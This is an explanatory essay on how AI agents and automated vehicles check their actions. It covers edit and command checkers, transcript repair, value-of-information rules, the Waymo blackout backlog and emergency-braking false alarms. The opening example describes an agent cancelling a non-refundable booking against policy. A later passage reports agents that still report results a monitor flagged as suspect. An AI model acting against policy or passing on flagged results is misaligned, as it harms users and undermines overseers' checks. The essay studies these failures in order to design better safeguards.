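An accurate reading can show that an action took effect, but not that it was the right action. *Reason Less, Verify More* gives the example of an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking against the airline's policy. If the agent then reads the booking to check that the cancellation went through, the check will pass.

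### Checking before the action

An agent can build a check into some of its actions. Suppose a coding agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit. The code the agent meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53, so the editing program overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent quotes the old code instead of giving line numbers, the editing program can search for that code and refuse the edit when it finds no match.

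In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how much this matters, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, he first created the correct final file, then wrote an instruction that should produce it, and finally changed the original file or the instruction's reference to it. Because the correct result was fixed in advance, he could classify each attempt as correct, refused or silently wrong without judging what the agent had meant.

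When a file had shifted by one line, edits located by line number silently corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Edits located by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in undisturbed files, because some files had several functions with the same name. Edits located by an exact quote of the old code never failed silently when ambiguous matches were rejected.

Requiring an exact quotation also blocks many good edits, for example when only the indentation has changed. Althoubi therefore wrote a program that accepts an inexact match if it is very close and clearly better than the next-best one. In 8,320 trials, it applied one edit wrongly without warning. But it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to disturbed files. A more permissive program correctly applied 98%, but made silent errors in 2.3% of cases.

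He also tested a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 that he had made invalid. Before a command ran, the checker tested whether its syntax was valid, whether the program existed, and whether the program's help text listed the options used. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

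Skipping one ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. But none of the invalid commands had an error in that kind of option, so the test couldn't show what skipping it would miss.

Four-fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, but a real agent probably makes far fewer mistakes. If it gets one command in 100 wrong, 10,000 commands would produce about 96 correct alarms and 693 false ones. Althoubi proposes blocking commands only for bad syntax or a missing program, and only warning the agent about a suspicious option. The two blocking checks caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms.

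The errors in both tests were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the tests don't show how many real mistakes the checkers would catch. Many invalid commands would have produced an error message even without a checker.

The service itself can block changes based on old information. For example, it can give each record a version number and reject a change if that number is different from when the agent read the record. Wang tested stronger safeguards of this general kind in cases where the data or the agent's permissions had changed. The safeguards reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points across 72 matched pairs.

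Checking a tool call before it runs cannot catch a bad response to a valid request. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks calls both before and after they run. The earlier checks rejected more calls, but only the later ones could catch responses that reported success without containing any results.

### A corrected record and an uncorrected environment

Software often shortens or repairs an agent's transcript before the same model or another one continues the task. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the edited transcript hides an error that is still in the environment.

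The experiment used planning tasks such as filling in a weekly meal plan. In each of 319 tasks, an agent was stopped after it made a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from one of four versions of the transcript, with the wrong entry still in the plan. The score is the share of the next few missing or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

| Transcript | Score |
|---|---|
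| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Rewritten to show the agent making the correct entry | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the correct entry | 65.8% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |

The rewritten transcript and the truthful note both contained the correct entry, but models did worse with the transcript and better with the note. A likely explanation is that models don't return to an entry that the transcript shows as finished, but this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the drop in performance came from entries the rewrite hadn't changed.

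Someone also had to know the right answer to write the truthful note. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used the simulated apps of AppWorld and varied the environment as well. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then either kept the change or removed it. Independently of that, they made the tool's response report either success or failure. The table gives the share of 1,040 runs in which the model then completed its task.

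| State of the database | Response reports success | Response reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

False reports of success and false reports of failure both lowered the success rate. In tasks where the original change had added a database record, false reports of failure also made duplicates more common. Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second record in 51% of runs after such a report, compared with 4% after a true report of success. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 19% and 11%.

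The researchers created these mismatches, so the results don't show how often such mismatches normally occur. The two responses also differed in more than whether they were true, because the failure message stated that no data had changed. In the first experiment, 71% of the runs used all 24 allowed steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

Still, the results are a good reason to repair the environment before tidying the transcript. If the environment can't be repaired, the transcript should keep the error visible.

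### Which sources are separate enough?

The table ranks sources an agent could use for a check, from least to most independent. The order is a judgement based partly on these studies and partly on what each source shares with the first reading.

| Source | What it shares with the first reading | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reading the same transcript | all the evidence | directly, with little benefit |
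| The same interface, read again | the service and any lasting fault in it | in simulation, with good results for missing replies |
| The same interface, asked a different question | the service, but a fault may make the answers inconsistent | in simulation and on real services |
| A different interface to the same facts | possibly the underlying database | not in a direct comparison |
| A person who looks at the result | depends on where the person looks | only with simulated people |

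*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides the best comparison of the first three. It examines services that ignore part of a request and return a plausible but wrong answer. Of 15 public research databases and similar services, 11 did this for at least one likely mistake, such as a misspelled filter, and one count was 691 times too large.

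Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many samples come from human livers, and the catalogue ignores the word "liver" and returns 120, the number of all human samples. Repeating the query gives the same answer, but the agent can detect the error by also asking for the number of other human samples and the number of all human samples. The first two counts should add up to the third. A working catalogue might return 30, 90 and 120, but the faulty one returns 120 for all three queries.

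The team tested this check with seven models on a simulated catalogue whose faults persisted when the agent repeated a question.

| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A second model can block results, without seeing the extra queries | 70.8% |
| A second model sees the extra queries and advises the agent | 71.2% |
| A second model sees the extra queries and can block results | 6.1% |
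| Ordinary software compares the counts and withholds bad ones | 1.7% |

The second model was almost useless until it had new readings, which fits Advani's finding that models judged transcripts poorly. Different models also often make the same errors, a separate problem that this result does not address.

New readings weren't enough either, because the agents tended to ignore warnings. When the second model flagged a count as suspect, the agent still reported it 77.4% of the time. Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, but the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 59%. Software that withholds the bad count produces more consistent results, but the agent then usually gives no answer instead of a correct one.

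This check won't detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent. If the catalogue has lost half its records, it might return 15, 45 and 60, which still add up. A separate catalogue of the same samples could reveal the loss, which is the main argument for using a different interface.

In the closest test of that idea, Dip and colleagues gave agents instructions for nine real services with one filter name changed. Checking each request against the service's published list of valid filters reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, about as much as their full system did. However, each list came from the same provider as the service, and it can expose a wrong filter name but not missing records.

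A different interface can also be worse than the original if it shows old data. A search page, for example, may take a few minutes to show a change. In Li's simulation, agents that checked whether an action had already been completed before retrying it created duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the source they read lagged, and in 0.8% when it was current.

Li's simulation also included a human operator, who could see the true outcome of any request that had returned an error and answered after 15 simulated minutes. When a service gave the strongest models no way to check for themselves, they asked the operator in 87% of faulty episodes. Actions the agents couldn't check themselves led to duplicates in 13% of episodes, compared with 28% when the agents could read an up-to-date list, because such a list doesn't show requests still on their way. The operator was simulated, as were the customers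 who could check their own phones in Advani's telecoms tasks.

A real operator may be busy, or may see the same outdated page as the agent. An operator who reads only the agent's transcript has no more evidence than a second model reading it would. To get new evidence, the operator has to open the mailbox or the customer's account.

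## When is another check worth its cost?

Opening a customer's account takes an operator a minute or two, and even an automatic check takes time and sometimes stops work that was going well. A system that checked everything would get little done, so its designers have to choose which checks it should make.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, includes a way to value a piece of information before getting it. The American engineer Ronald Howard explained the method in "Information Value Theory" (1966). It compares how well a decision will turn out on average without the information with how well it will turn out on average if the decision-maker sees the information first. The difference is the *value of information*, the most that anyone should give up to get the information.

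A reading has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. If a drone's software will stop the motors whatever the squat switch indicates, reading the switch has no value, even if the switch is accurate.

### A rule for one check

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $5,000 invoice into a bank account that it believes belongs to a supplier. It can first compare the account number with the company's records. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

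| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the agent's belief is wrong | 1% |
| d | share of errors that the check catches | 90% |
| L | loss if the agent acts on a wrong belief | $5,000 |
| c | cost of making the check | $0.10 |
| f | chance of a false alarm when the belief is right | 7% |
| D | cost of a false alarm, such as a person's time | $20 |

Without the check, the average loss is p × L, or $50 per payment. With it, a tenth of the errors still get through, which costs $5 on average, and the agent also pays for the check and for false alarms. The check is worth making when what it saves is more than what it costs:

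p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D.

Here the left side is $45 and the right side is about $1.49, so the agent should check. For a $50 invoice the left side is $0.45, which is too little to justify the check.

For the $50 invoice, the check wouldn't be worth running even if it were free. When the alarm goes off, the account number has only about an 11.5% chance of being wrong, because false alarms are much more common than errors. Paying anyway would lose about $5.75 on average, while stopping would cost about $17.70. The agent should therefore ignore the alarm, which means the reading has no value by Howard's definition.

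Most of the $1.49 comes from false alarms. Halving the price of the check would save 5 cents, while halving the false-alarm rate would save 69 cents. Elon Musk has argued that radar gives a car's software more noise. In these terms, he is claiming that radar's false alarms cost more than its extra detections are worth.

The value of d should include only errors that the agent acts on, since agents often ignore warnings, as Dip and colleagues found.

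### Adding a second check

After the first check, a wrong account number still gets through about once in 1,000 payments. Suppose the company adds a second check with the same costs. If its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 90% of the remaining errors, saving about $4.50 per payment at a cost of about $1.50. If it catches only 20% of them, it saves about $1 and isn't worth adding.

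Both versions of the second check could catch 90% of errors when tested alone. Of 100 errors, the weaker version might catch 88 of the 90 that the first check catches, but only two of the ten that it misses. A designer therefore has to test a second check on the errors that the first one missed. It can catch fewer of them than hoped even when the sensors are as different as a camera and a lidar, as the nuScenes data showed.

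### Losses that are hard to price

Designers rarely know p or L, but they can work out the break-even value of either one and judge whether the real value is higher. With the other figures unchanged, checking the account number is worthwhile if the possible loss is above about $165. A designer can judge that losing ten years of family photographs would be worse than that without putting an exact price on them. For the $5,000 invoice, the check is worthwhile if the agent's belief is wrong more than about once in 3,000 payments.

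If someone can undo an action, L is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm in the meantime. If an agent moves the wrong files to a trash folder instead of deleting them permanently, its user loses a few minutes rather than the files. Designers can often make an action reversible instead of adding a check, for example by keeping a backup or holding payments for a day. This also protects against errors that no check would have caught.

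The average loss can also understate what a check is worth. A 1% chance of losing $5,000 is an average loss of $50, but a business with only $5,000 in the bank could sensibly pay more than $50 to avoid that risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Even when lives are at stake and L is very large, another check is certain to be worthwhile only if a false alarm is harmless. A landed drone that keeps its propellers turning for another minute because of a false alarm wastes a little power, but a car that brakes for nothing on a freeway may be hit from behind. In the car's case, D includes lives too, so designers have to estimate how often each kind of accident would happen.

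### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go, then waits for the answer.

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its staff usually respond promptly and that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests to staff rose far above normal. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited for replies at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

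According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of them.

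A small increase in requests can cause long waits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 a minute they keep up. At 25 a minute the backlog grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car's request might be reasonable if no other car were asking, but the cost of a check, c, rises when one event makes hundreds of cars ask together. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) made a similar criticism, saying that remote assistance may struggle with gridlock if it treats each car as independent.

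Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". Staffing may have contributed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo also wanted to get riders to their destinations before suspending service, as one of its managers explained at a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco.

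Much of the burden fell on other people. According to San Francisco's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

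The city admits it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that its staff were too busy to record everything. Still, a company that counted only its own delays when deciding how often cars should ask for confirmation would have set c much too low.

Waymo has since made two changes that affect the checks. A sudden increase in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also tell its cars that a region is blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

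The second change makes sense in terms of the value of information. On an ordinary day a dark traffic signal is surprising, and the car may have misread it. During a known blackout dark signals are expected, so a remote worker will nearly always confirm the car's reading, and the answer will rarely change what the car does. Waymo's two accounts don't include how often staff had told a car not to go, and without that figure we can't calculate how much safety the checks had provided.

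The change also creates a new shared source of error. If Waymo marks the wrong area, or doesn't remove the mark after the power returns, every car there gets the same false information. Each car's cameras can still detect a working light, so the mistake isn't necessarily dangerous.

### How often do brakes act for nothing?

Automatic emergency braking is a check on whoever is driving. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers tune the brakes so that they almost never react to false obstacles, because needless braking risks a rear-end collision, and accept that they will miss more real ones. The paper proposes braking that builds up gently, which makes a false alarm less dangerous and so lets the system act on weaker evidence. This reduces D, whereas most designers try to reduce f.

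The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks with radar-based systems from two companies for more than three million miles and examined every automatic braking event.

| What the system braked for | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| a real object, just before a crash, near-crash or similar conflict | 31% | 60% |
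| a real object, but no emergency manoeuvre was necessary | 68% | 13% |
| no valid object | 0.4% | 27% |

Company A's system had almost no false alarms if the term covers only braking for something that isn't there. If it covers all unnecessary braking, more than two-thirds of Company A's events were false alarms, compared with 40% for Company B. Most of the events without a valid object were mild. On average, they lasted 0.1 seconds without slowing the truck for Company A, and 0.29 seconds with light braking for Company B. About 97% of warnings about stationary objects were false for both companies, often because the radar had picked up an overhead object or something beside a curve.

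These trucks are now more than ten years old, and newer systems appear to do better. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), who all work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, report in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* that the company's learned braking program had more than 100 valid activations for every false one. For the first 10 million kilometres, the program only recorded when it would have braked, and company experts reviewed each event. The ratio doesn't include hazards that the program missed, and the paper doesn't give the number of activations, so outsiders can't calculate the false alarms per kilometre.

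The same paper compares several versions of the program in simulation. Both scores run up to 100, and higher is better.

| Version | Avoiding or softening collisions | Not braking needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| fixed rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| trained on labelled examples only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| also trained on unlabelled driving, standard method | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| also trained on unlabelled driving, Li Auto's method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

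The standard method prevented more harm but braked needlessly much more often. Li Auto's method improved both scores, partly by discarding training labels that marked a scene as dangerous when any collision was more than ten seconds away. A designer can therefore sometimes catch more errors and reduce false alarms by interpreting the same readings better.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, as with Althoubi's checker for shell commands. In simulations of vehicles crossing a car's path, the backup brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) engaged in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings (1.1%). If only one crossing in 10,000 on real roads would end in a collision, then in a million crossings the brake would engage correctly about 76 times and needlessly about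 11,000 times. The real ratio would probably be better, since most everyday crossings are farther from a collision than the ones researchers choose to simulate.

A more sensitive brake can be unusable if it brakes too often without cause. The first version of a camera-based brake described in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 simulated frontal collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong, mainly for cars parked along the curb. The program drew a rectangle around each parked car, and when the camera viewed the car at an angle, the corners of the rectangle stuck out into the lane.

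False alarms are hard to count on real roads because when a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) identifies this as a basic obstacle to judging automatic emergency braking systems in ordinary traffic. The field figures therefore depend partly on the reviewers' judgement.

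### Letting the agent decide when to look

A fixed schedule of checks wastes effort when little has changed and misses sudden changes, as the twice-daily rooftop scans did at Tolleson. In *active sensing*, the agent chooses when to take a reading. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) describes a simple version for agents that learn by trial and error. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to measure the state of its environment or rely on its own estimate. Each measurement reduces its reward, but the reward also depends on the true state even when the agent doesn't measure it, so skipping too many measurements loses more reward than it saves.

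*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) surveys this research and gives examples where measuring is expensive, including medicine, materials design, and robots on other planets or in the deep sea.

The checking rule gives a rough estimate of how long such an agent should wait between readings. Suppose a belief was right at the last reading, and the chance that it has become false grows by 0.01 percentage points a minute. A new reading costs $1 and is always correct, and acting on a false belief costs $500. The reading is worth taking once the chance of error exceeds 0.2%, which happens after 20 minutes. If a reading costs $5, the agent should wait 100 minutes.

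This works for beliefs that go out of date, but not for sensors that give false readings. In the 2020 version, a measurement always returns the true state, so the agent only has to learn when to measure, not whether to trust the result.

A software agent can also get information by asking a person, but this interrupts them. Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores how much depends on the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply Howard's idea instead. The model lists possible questions, estimates how likely each answer is and how it would act on that answer, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

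Two of their tasks show how the value of a question depends on the stakes. A correct guess in an animal-guessing game was worth 1 point, and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Suppose a model is 70% sure in both tasks, and a question would raise its chance of being right to 90%. Asking would then raise its expected score by 0.2 points in the game and 2 points in the diagnosis. If each question deducts half a point, the model should ask only in the diagnosis. An agent that asked whenever its confidence was below 80% would ask in both tasks.

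Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a related approach for agents that use tools, which ask only when the answer should make their later tool calls more successful. Both methods mainly find out what the user wants, such as which supplier to pay, rather than what happened in the environment, such as whether the payment arrived.

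The main weakness of leaving the choice to the agent is that the agent has to estimate p itself. Dong and colleagues take both the probabilities and the likely answers from the language model, so a model that is confident but wrong will calculate that asking isn't worthwhile. An agent that is 99.99% sure of an account number would value the check on a $5,000 invoice at $0.45 and skip it, even if the agent gets one account number in 100 wrong. The company can avoid this by taking p from its records of past payments and having ordinary software decide when to check.
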